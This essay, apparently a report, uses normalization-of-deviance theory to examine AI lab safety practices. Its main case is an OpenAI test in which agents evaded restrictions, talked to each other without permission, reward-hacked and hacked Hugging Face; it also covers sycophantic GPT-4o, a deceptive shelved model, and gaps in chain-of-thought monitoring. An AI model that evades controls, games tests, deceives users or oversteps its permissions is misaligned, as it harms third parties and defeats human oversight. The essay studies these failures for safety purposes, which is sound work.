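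OpenAI partly blames the way it sorts incidents. It writes that agents' behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security, and that recognising a problem can take people from several specialist teams. Security staff look for holes in software, while alignment researchers study what a model tends to do and why. The July outage went to security staff, who responded quickly by their own standards. They found how the agents had taken over the service, blocked that route and reported the flaw to the software's developer.

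However, this response treated the agents much like outside intruders. If leaders had known that separate agents were advising one another on how to get around restrictions, they might have asked why OpenAI's own models were doing this and whether they would do it again. NASA made a similar mistake in 1983, when it treated repairing the orbiter's tiles as enough to close its first anomaly report on foam lost from the bipod ramp.

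The rebuilt service had fewer holes, but the models had not changed. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company traces the behaviour to four habits:

- cheating to earn a high score
- refusing to give up on tasks that seemed impossible
- communicating without permission
- taking on goals from other agents

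The test offered many opportunities for these habits to appear. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some agents could work on those for far longer than OpenAI's products allow. Those 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI had also trained the research model while the first message board was in use. It later found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings in forbidden ways during one of the model's training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Unlike a shuttle booster joint, a model in training can learn from the faults that engineers tolerate, so a lab that leaves a bad behaviour alone for six weeks may end up with a model that is better at it.

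### Did anyone come to see it as normal?

The response to the June 27 alert fits Vaughan's five-step cycle fairly well. The alert was a signal of danger, responders acknowledged it and reviewed the evidence, on-call staff advised that the test could continue, and it did. The case also had a clear original standard, which is often missing with AI models, since OpenAI had not allowed these agents to contact one another or use the internet.

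But a single decision may just be a mistake. To count as normalization, it would have to make the next such decision easier, as NASA's acceptance of O-ring erosion in 1984 made it easier to accept blow-by in 1985. OpenAI has published nothing showing that the June responders knew about the late May sighting, let alone relied on it. The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board, so they can't have taken it as a precedent. Evidence of structural secrecy in July therefore weakens the case that those leaders had grown used to the problem.

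The period was also short. NASA flew with O-ring damage for more than four years, whereas about six and a half weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff may have seen and the breach. Elapsed time alone is weak evidence, however, because a lab can run more tests in a week than NASA flew missions in the shuttle's whole history. The number of times people looked at the behaviour and let it pass is what matters, and the public record contains only two or three.

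Zvi Mowshowitz judges the same record much more harshly in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). Mowshowitz considers the most alarming failure by far to be that staff saw the agents communicating, let them continue and did not tell the people in charge, and finds this less forgivable than failing to notice. Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI expected its models to keep trying to get around their restrictions and had become so comfortable with this that neither blocked attempts nor occasional successes seemed worth reporting.

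If that is right, it is normalization of deviance that began well before May. Some of what OpenAI writes is consistent with this. The company describes reward hacking as a long-standing problem that it constantly patches and that is found in every current frontier model. It adds that during training it can be hard to tell a forbidden shortcut from a clever one. People who deal with cheating models every day could easily see a message board as just another trick. NASA reasoned similarly when it labelled foam damage "in-family".

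Mowshowitz infers what people believed from what they did. As Mowshowitz complains, OpenAI published almost none of its employees' reasoning. The timeline could have been the same whether staff were used to misbehaviour, misunderstood it or were too busy to think about it.

### Confusion, overload or poor security

Confusion is a plausible explanation for June 27. ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI runs it with some safeguards switched off to see what the model can do. A tool that detects hacking might well raise an alert during such a test. Once responders traced the alert to ExploitGym, they may have thought that explained it, even though the agents were acting outside the part of the system they had permission to attack.

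The behaviour was also new. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. Other labs were caught unprepared too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Still, only part of what staff saw was unfamiliar. Agents chatting on a message board may have seemed like a curiosity, but any security engineer knows something is wrong when an isolated test reaches the internet.

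Overload is harder to assess. The agents produced a lot of material, including about 70,000 messages in the week that METR and Redwood studied, and the staff who responded to the July outage had a broken service to restore, so overload is a reasonable guess. But OpenAI doesn't say how many alerts its on-call staff handled in June or how long they spent on this one.

There is more evidence that OpenAI's security was generally weak. In *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, five people familiar with the matter describe internal complaints from as early as before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Employees took their concerns to top leaders and the board, and some thought afterward that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily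 in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted storage.

Those complaints were mostly that spies and thieves could learn OpenAI's secrets too easily, so they are only indirect evidence about how it handled escaping agents. They also suggest a problem other than normalization of deviance, because if OpenAI's security had always been loose, there might have been no strict practice to drift away from. Poor practice from the start can be just as dangerous, but the remedy is to set a proper standard for the first time.

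A gap in OpenAI's monitoring fits this reading. Before the breach, the company already used monitors to read the chain of thought of most of its internal coding agents and in many of its training runs, but not in these hacking tests. During the attack, one agent wrote that it was attacking a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized". Others refused to take part because they considered it unethical. No person or monitor was reading what the agents wrote at the time.

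### Pressure to finish the tests

The third part of Vaughan's explanation is the culture of production. The main evidence for it at OpenAI is a September 2026 New York Times investigation, republished in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a further passage in which the employees say that no additional security protocols followed.

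A Chinese-language summary, *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (凤凰网, 2026), adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Employees told the newspaper that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved.

This is strong evidence of schedule pressure, but it fits the rival theory of amoral calculation about as well as it fits Vaughan's. In her account, pressure worked mostly through assumptions that NASA's engineers hardly noticed. Here, someone raised a specific safety gap and an executive answered by citing the release date. The theories differ on whether the executives thought they were running a serious risk. They may have read the emails as a request for better monitoring that was desirable but not essential, and believed that the test environment would hold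 anyway. It is hard to know because the full exchange is not public.

The release date also explains only part of what happened. The model that drove most of the attack was a research prototype with no planned release, so OpenAI could have stopped testing it without delaying a product. But OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release, on the same tasks, and staff used to hurrying that model through may have hurried the prototype too.

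The July 7 restart is the easiest of the recorded decisions to explain, because the people in charge lacked a fact that their colleagues had. The June 27 advice looks more like a case of staff receiving an ambiguous signal with no clear rule for handling it. Normalization may still explain the wider attitude at OpenAI, especially towards models that test their limits, but two or three sightings in six weeks are not enough to show that it does.

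### "Could" or "should"

OpenAI published its technical report and a blog post about the incident on the same day. It wrote in the report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the post it wrote that they "should have". It also admitted in the post that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and passed them on contributed to the incident.

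The difference between "could" and "should" matters, although it may only reflect two different editors. "Could" means only that an earlier response was possible, which is true of nearly every accident, while writing "should" concedes that staff had enough information at the time to act differently. Staff can fairly say that a faint clue is obvious only in hindsight, but that excuse is less convincing for June 27, when responders had already identified both the message board and the movement through the network.

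It is also slightly worrying that OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, produced by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Thiokol's engineers thought much the same about the cold flight of January 1985. A lab that regards each incident as a freak event will have trouble seeing a pattern. But OpenAI acted as if the incident might well recur. It called the breach a "warning shot", shut down the research model and paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. In August it also reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security, according to one of the people AsiaOne cites. NASA took no comparable steps to deal with the O-rings until after the Challenger crew had died.

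### The 30-minute rule

As one remedy, OpenAI has connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a system that pages security staff and researchers at any hour when it detects something severe, such as a breach of a critical security boundary. The burden of proof is on anyone who wants to dismiss the alert, because OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

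On June 27, staff seem to have asked whether there was enough reason to stop, and decided there was not. The new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If responders think after half an hour that an alert is 90 percent likely to be false, they should still pause the test, whereas under the old approach they would probably let it run. Robert Lund faced the opposite rule on the eve of the Challenger launch, when the burden of proof was on those who wanted to stop.

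Following this rule is also less disruptive than scrubbing a shuttle launch. Pausing a test loses some computing time and annoys a few researchers. A junior person doesn't have to win an argument with a senior one, since the pause is the default when nobody knows.

If the rule had existed on June 27 and had covered that alert, the test should have stopped two weeks before the breach, because the activity was real. But responders had correctly traced the alert to a hacking test, and a tired engineer could call that a false alarm. The rule therefore needs a definition of "false alarm" that excludes real misbehaviour, even when staff have an explanation for it. Someone also needs to track how often staff dismiss alerts. If most pages turn out to be harmless, people may get into the habit of declaring them harmless within a few minutes, and the rule would gradually become less effective.

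The rule would not have helped much in the other two cases either. The team in late May saw the behaviour for itself, and OpenAI has not said that an automatic alert was involved. Its planned escalation procedure is supposed to cover reports from employees as well as alerts from monitors. In early July, responders stopped the agents by taking the service offline. Their mistake came two days later, when testing resumed before anyone in charge understood what had happened. Preventing that would require a similar burden of proof for restarting. A test would stay off until someone could explain the behaviour and show that it had stopped.

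OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who may approve a restart. It has also applied something like this standard to its largest planned training run, which was still on hold in late August while the company ran smaller experiments to gather evidence that its models were behaving as intended.

Most of OpenAI's other remedies increase monitoring or restrict what agents can access. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. It has isolated risky tests more strictly from the internet and from its other systems, and it is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had also begun rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

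OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had studied the incident and improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so the monitors would probably do less well against a new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI also had a warning on June 27, two weeks before the breach.

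In August, OpenAI said it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response to the early signs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, has a section on incident response and disclosure. To tell normalization from confusion, a review would have to establish what the team in late May wrote down and whom it told, and what the on-call staff in June thought was happening when they let the test continue.

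## Are AI labs lowering their standards for model behaviour, or learning?

When a lab rewrites its safety rules, it may be giving in to pressure or correcting a mistake, and the new rules can look the same either way. Barkett and colleagues suggest looking at what happened before the revision. They expect a lab that is learning to revise its rules after new safety findings, and one that is drifting under pressure to revise them after competitors' moves. They also expect drift to make the wording more permissive and entrench provisions about competitors, while learning would refine or strengthen the thresholds that trigger safeguards. They leave this test to future work.

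### What could confound the test

NASA would have passed the first half of this test. In 1984 the agency accepted O-ring erosion because of a calculation and a laboratory test, not because of a competitor. The engineers Vaughan studied lowered their standard after examining the damage, so a revision that follows a safety finding may still be normalization of deviance. The test is better at identifying labs that lower their standards to keep up with a rival.

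It helps to use both halves together:

| What came before the revision | Stricter rules | Looser rules |
|---|---|---|
| A safety finding | Learning | Learning that a danger was overstated, or normalization as at NASA |
| A competitor's move | Copying a rival's better practice | Drift under competition |

The stricter result in the second row does happen. In a footnote to the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI noted that two of its new reports, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards, paralleled an Anthropic policy.

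Timing is a bigger problem, because events in AI are so frequent that most revisions come soon after both a rival's release and a safety finding. Suppose that rivals' releases and safety findings each arrive at random, about once every two weeks. In the 30 days before any given revision, there is an 88 percent chance of at least one rival release, and a 78 percent chance of both a release and a finding. Someone could therefore usually find a recent event to support either explanation. There are also very few revisions to study. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and its second in April 2025, and was rewriting it again by August 2026.

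A rival's release can also be relevant to safety decisions. If another company releases a dangerous model with no safeguards, people who want to misuse AI can use that model instead, so a careful lab's safeguards prevent less harm than before. The lab might then have good reason to relax them, or it might be using the rival's release as an excuse.

Finally, labs respond to politicians as well as to rivals and test results. TechSpot reported that OpenAI announced a slowdown in its AI development just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. The announcement also followed the Hugging Face breach, so it had at least two possible causes other than pressure from competitors.

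### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

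Automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Experienced staff talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

OpenAI then had to choose between the measurements and the testers' impressions. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and a week later said that decision was "the wrong call".

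Roger Boisjoly had been in a similar position when NASA's managers asked him to quantify his worry about cold O-rings. In both cases, experienced people sensed that something was wrong, but the numbers seemed to support going ahead. OpenAI's numbers, however, came from a trial that measured what users liked, and users will probably like both a more helpful model and one that flatters them. OpenAI therefore could not tell from the trial which kind of model it had built.

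OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI also promised to treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the user trials looked good. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used its tests of deception and hallucination mainly to track progress. The change moves the burden of proof a little towards the people who want to launch.

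The case has some features of normalization. OpenAI's Model Spec, a published guide to how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". But there is no sign that OpenAI had looked at earlier sycophancy and decided that it was acceptable, and it had no release test for sycophancy. It had also released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and the model might have become a bit more flattering with each one without anyone measuring it.

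### Following deception through the system cards

A series of system cards should provide better evidence than a single release, since a lab whose standards were drifting would describe a behaviour in gradually milder terms as it got worse. Deception of users is a useful behaviour to track at OpenAI, because the company promised in 2025 that such deception could block a launch.

The early figures were encouraging. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported deceptive answers in 2.1 percent of a large sample of typical conversations, down from 4.8 percent for its earlier model o3. On a separate test of deception in coding tasks, the rate fell from about 47 percent to 17 percent.

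Those numbers are hard to compare with the ones from 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one test of deception in coding and another with a broken search tool. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) had a page called "Blocker Deception", a heading absent from the alignment chapter of Astra's card. Even when a test's name stays the same, the lab may have replaced tasks that had become too easy with harder ones. The rate could then rise only because the test was harder, or stay steady even though the model had improved.

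Some of the new tests are clearly a response to things going wrong. Astra's card has sections on unintended communication between agents and on a honeypot, a temptation planted for models stuck on difficult hacking problems. Both deal with behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. A learning organization should add tests like these. But a new test has no earlier results, so it cannot show whether the behaviour was getting worse before anyone measured it, and a lab that keeps improving its tests will always have a short record.

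Astra scored zero on the honeypot test, while its predecessor scored 48 percent. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI clarified how the honeypot related to Astra's training and which tests it had built only after training. The relationship matters because a model that has practised on similar temptations may do well on the test and still misbehave elsewhere. OpenAI also warned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". That warning is the opposite of the false assurance that Barkett and colleagues expect from labs, although OpenAI added it only after the release.

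Models' awareness of being tested is even harder to track. Astra's card measures "verbalized metagaming", which is when a model reasons in its written chain of thought about how someone will grade or reward it. OpenAI changed both the name and the content of this section in the same revision, so a comparison with other models could depend on which version of the card a reader used.

The measure also depends on how much a model writes down. Suppose one model thinks about being graded in 20 percent of tests and writes the thought down 60 percent of the time. Monitors would see it in 12 percent of tests. If the next model has the thought in 30 percent of tests but writes it down only 30 percent of the time, monitors would see it in 9 percent. The lab would report an improvement even though the thought had become 50 percent more common. These numbers are invented, but the problem applies to Astra,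 which has much more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol had.

Anthropic's verdicts are no easier to interpret, because they mostly compare each model with a recent predecessor. To tell whether the standard has dropped, someone would have to run the same tests on all the models, including the oldest.

### What OpenAI changed in its framework

Readers can compare versions of a lab's safety framework because the old ones remain public. OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework a "living document", so revising it did not break a promise.

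The change to the release limit attracted the most attention. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company had dropped its rule of releasing only models with a risk of "medium" or below. This is a smaller step down than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could already release a highly capable model if its safeguards brought the score down to medium. Under the 2025 version, it may release a model with High capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

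The main difference is that "sufficiently" leaves more to the judgment of the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leaders than a score of medium did, which was a fixed category with a written definition. But the 2025 version also requires a report that lists the ways a severe harm could happen and the evidence that safeguards would prevent each one. OpenAI explained that it had removed the words "low" and "medium" because those levels "were not operationally involved" in its work, which is a slightly odd explanation because medium had marked the limit for release.

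OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It argued that the danger did not meet its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that society needed broader solutions. It kept other rules on persuasion, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Both labs were well informed and had much the same evidence, so their opposite conclusions probably mean that something else influenced at least one of them, or that they disagree about what such a framework is for.

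The sycophantic GPT-4o update, released ten days after the new framework, shows a gap in it. The framework covers small updates only if they make a model unexpectedly more capable, and this one made GPT-4o more agreeable but not more capable. There is no sign that the framework led to the update, and flattery is different from political manipulation.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the revision partly to the company's own testing, advice from outside experts and lessons from the field, all of which suggest learning. It also says that OpenAI was releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up, with deeper expert studies to check them. Changing safety tests to fit the release schedule is close to what Vaughan means by a culture of production, although a fast automated test is better than a slow one that nobody has time to run.

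### Clauses about competitors

The 2025 version also let OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI set several conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
- Lowering the safeguards must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's.

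These conditions are stricter than critics sometimes suggest. If two labs both followed them, neither could undercut the other. But if a third lab followed no such rule, both could lower their safeguards to just above its level. OpenAI would then no longer be held to the safeguards it thought necessary before it considered other labs.

OpenAI was the last of the three big labs to add a provision like this. Anthropic had written in October 2024 that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. In that case, Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Within about six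 months, all three had made their standards partly conditional on their competitors', which is one of the patterns Barkett and colleagues predict under drift.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. In its first policy, from 2023, it had promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards were not ready for a more capable model. Under the 2026 version, it no longer promised to do this if other developers did not. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In place of the promise, it committed to publishing regular risk reports.

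This argument might be correct. A pause by one company does little good if three others continue, and the public has learned things from the risk reports that it would not have learned otherwise. But the same argument was available in 2023, when Anthropic also had competitors, so it does not really explain why the company changed its mind. By the time it did, its models were getting closer to the thresholds, so keeping the promise had become more likely to require a sacrifice.

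However, Anthropic made this trade deliberately, whether or not it was wise. The company knew what it was giving up, announced the decision and defended it. It would be wrong to call this normalization of deviance, because the engineers Vaughan studied did not realise how far they had moved.

### When the tests stop working

The change at Anthropic that looks most like NASA's attracted less notice. To decide whether a model needs stricter safeguards, the company tests whether it could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they no longer showed whether it could. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

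Admitting that a test has stopped working is a sign of learning, and NASA did much worse when it relied on Crater to assess the foam strike on Columbia. But Anthropic's replacement, asking 16 of its staff, is weak evidence. All 16 said no, but at the usual confidence level that is compatible with as many as 17 percent of such staff saying yes, by the same calculation that applies to 24 safe shuttle flights. The staff could be sincere, as the engineers at Thiokol were, but they also worked for the company whose release depended on their answer.

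Failing the automated tests was supposed to show that a model was below the threshold. When a model passed nearly all of them, one might have expected Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed until someone showed otherwise. Instead, it looked for other evidence that the model was still below the threshold. This was defensible because the tests covered only part of a researcher's job, but if Anthropic does the same with each new model, the threshold will gradually lose its meaning.

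### The first Critical model

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that if a model reached Critical capability in hacking, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It had not yet specified those safeguards, and said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

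In August 2026 it became clear that Astra might do so. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered its original framework obsolete for models that could hack on their own. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of the need to prepare for similar developments outside the company. OpenAI therefore gave two reasons for the rewrite, a safety finding and its competitors' progress, and the test cannot separate them.

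On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level. It described the safeguards that such a model required, but linked its mention of the framework to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI released Astra two days later, so it seems to have released its first Critical model before publishing the update it had expected to finish first.

This was probably not a violation. OpenAI had written only that it expected to update the framework, and it could resume development once it had specified suitable safeguards, which it did. It also slowed the release and improved its monitoring, which took substantially more computing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the increase at about 20 percent. These steps are all evidence of learning.

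The order of events is still a concern, because OpenAI wrote its requirements for a Critical model when it already had one waiting for release. NASA similarly set the running limit for its turbine blades at the point where it had already found cracks. When people write a standard for a product that is already finished, they find it hard to write one that the product would fail.

### A model that failed

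The best evidence against drift is OpenAI's decision, confirmed on September 28, 2026, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

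OpenAI shelved its newest AI model and decided to work on the safety of its next models instead. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI released a model with a behaviour problem because other results looked good. In 2025 it promised to let such problems block a launch, and 17 months later it kept that promise even though doing so was expensive. Competition cannot easily explain the decision, because commercial pressure favoured releasing the more capable model. NASA, by contrast, delayed many launches but never because of O-ring erosion.

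There are some reasons for caution. OpenAI made the decision two months after its agents broke into another company, when another embarrassing incident would have been unusually damaging. The same results might have passed in a quieter year. The delay was also fairly short, since GPT-6.2 came out seven weeks later. And the public accounts compare GPT-6.1 with its predecessor but don't include the standard it had to meet. OpenAI may have a fixed limit on deception, or it may have noticed only that deception increased from one model to the next, and an increase large enough to stop a release is the easiest kind of drift to catch.

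One refusal is also hard to interpret without knowing how often OpenAI has said yes. The public hears which models labs release and, rarely, that a lab has shelved one, but not which of the released models narrowly passed after an argument.

### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta each reported that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. If staff at all three labs had seen this and let it pass, that would suggest the whole industry had come to accept it.

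Anthropic's incidents do not fit that description, because the company's monitoring failed to catch them and it found them only afterwards, in old transcripts. It had not decided to accept what the models had done.

A company can get used to not checking, though. Anthropic already had a familiar name, "overeagerness", for models that overstepped their permissions. It is unclear from Anthropic's public account whether staff had agreed that they should check these tests and then stopped doing so. If they had, that would be normalization of a different deviation, but if they never had such a rule, there was no standard to drift from.

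Less is known about Meta. The Axios report that mentions its disclosure shows that the hacking took place, but not when Meta's staff first learned of it or what they did about it.

Both companies disclosed the incidents without waiting for a disaster, and Anthropic searched for them. But they did so after OpenAI's breach had made such behaviour a public issue. By the timing test, this counts as a response to both safety information and a competitor, which is another reason not to rely on timing alone.

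### What former employees have said

People who have left a lab may describe aspects of working there that it was not willing to publish. Barkett and colleagues point to three former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, and write that several such accounts describe standards eroding as successive releases caused no visible harm.

The best-known statements describe something slightly different from normalization. Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning future models, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that September that the company had repeatedly put fast releases ahead of rigorous testing. These are serious charges from people in a position to know, but in a case of normalization, one would expect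 the witnesses to say that the leaders, and perhaps they themselves, had thought each decision was fine at the time.

Barkett and colleagues hope that agreement between independent accounts will strengthen the case, but these accounts are not very independent. All three men worked at the same company, and Kokotajlo and Saunders signed the same open letter in June 2024. People who resign in protest are also more critical than those who stay. The bias could run the other way too, because some critics may have kept quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or else lose their shares.

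The main limitation is that the three had left before the GPT-4o update, the 2025 framework and everything that happened in 2026. Their evidence can help establish where OpenAI's standards stood in 2024, but not which way they have moved since.

### A verdict on each record

| Record | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Learning | OpenAI withdrew it within days and let behaviour problems block later launches |
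| System cards | Undecidable | The tests, the definitions and the models' openness all changed |
| Competitor clauses and Anthropic's dropped promise to pause | Drift by Barkett and colleagues' test, though deliberate | The rules became looser, and the labs gave competitors as the reason |
| OpenAI's release limit and rules for Critical models | Undecidable | Stricter safeguards came with more room for judgment |
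| Anthropic's staff survey | Undecidable, with a risk of drift | The old tests had stopped working, but the replacement was weaker |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Learning | OpenAI gave up a more capable model because of its behaviour |
| Anthropic's incidents | Learning, after a failure to notice | The company searched for them and published them |
| Meta's incidents | Undecidable | The public record does not show when staff knew |
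| Former employees' testimony | Undecidable | It covers one company and ends in 2024 |

In this table, the labs look better when responding to past failures than when making promises about the future. OpenAI's two clearest cases of learning both followed public embarrassments, and the clearest loosening was in rules that had not yet forced anyone to stop.

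## Does caring about safety prevent the drift, and what else does?

Many people at frontier labs are openly afraid of what AI could do, but NASA's history gives reasons to doubt that this fear protects them from the drift. Concern helps people notice problems without determining how their organization responds.

### Sincere people with a shifted standard

In October 2003, two months after the Columbia accident report came out, NASA invited Vaughan to a retreat for its leaders. Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited* (2006) that people who had been at the agency during the Challenger accident had tears in their eyes when they spoke of Columbia. They were determined to prevent a third accident, and she believed them.

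Yet the administrator who opened the retreat said headquarters was checking what it would mean to "legally comply" with the recommendations, rather than fully comply. NASA's chief, Sean O'Keefe, had promised full compliance on television that August. One of the leaders asked in frustration which kind of compliance to tell the staff to expect.

Schedule pressure had also returned before shuttle flights resumed. In December, NASA headquarters advertised for a three-year study of the agency's culture. Applicants had three weeks over Christmas to apply, later extended by ten days. Headquarters wanted data on cultural change within six months, in time for a review of whether the shuttle could fly again.

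Sincere concern can fail to prevent the drift because people worry about what surprises them, and normalization changes what surprises them. Roger Boisjoly was frightened by a launch far colder than any before it, but he had been fairly comfortable with earlier flights that damaged the same seals. In the invented lab, models overrode restrictions in 1 percent of runs at first and 3.8 percent six releases later. A conscientious reviewer who would never approve a doubling would have approved all six releases, because no single step came close to doubling the rate. Being more conscientious would not have helped this reviewer without the first test result to compare against.

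People who trust their own motives may also trust their own exceptions too much. An engineer who would never risk a crew to save a schedule may assume, for that reason, that the schedule has not affected the decision. This worry is plausible but not well measured. Labs have a version of it that NASA did not, because fear of AI can also be a reason to keep building it, while fear of an accident was a reason not to launch. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. Only people who think they are among the careful ones can use that argument, and it seems stronger the more they fear AI.

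Knowing the history does not prevent the drift either. NASA's managers knew about Challenger, and they watched the boosters closely while foam kept falling. At a dinner after the Columbia report, two administrators told Vaughan that the lead engineers in the two accidents had similar personalities, since both had raised their concerns to a certain level and then stopped. They asked her why NASA could not just change the engineers.

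### What worried people contribute

Still, nearly every warning in this history came from someone who was worried. Boisjoly wrote memos, Rodney Rocha asked for pictures of Columbia, and two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its models during tests. The organizations ignored or lost these warnings, but indifferent staff would have raised fewer of them.

Todd La Porte, a political scientist who studies organizations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, thinks error reporting helps them avoid accidents. According to the summary of his work in *NASA Cultures*, these organizations are unusually willing to reward people who discover and report errors, without assigning blame. Worried staff are more likely to look for errors.

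Concern about safety is also more useful in someone with authority. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, signed a public letter in July 2026 about the dangers of rapid AI progress, and two months later she explained why the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. One case can't show that the company shelved the model because of her concern, especially since the decision came so soon after the Hugging Face breach.

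Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness of a risk does not prevent normalization while the organizational structures that produce it remain. They admit that this is "easier to assert than to verify empirically". They also point out that talking about safety is part of some labs' commercial identity, which makes those labs' public statements weaker evidence of what their staff believe.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

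The letter Jain signed is better evidence of belief because individuals put their names to it. It appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. The full text, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and warns of a real risk that progress accelerates "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

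The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signature list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. By early August the count was 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Using staff numbers from LinkedIn, Andrew Trask estimated on the first evening that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed.

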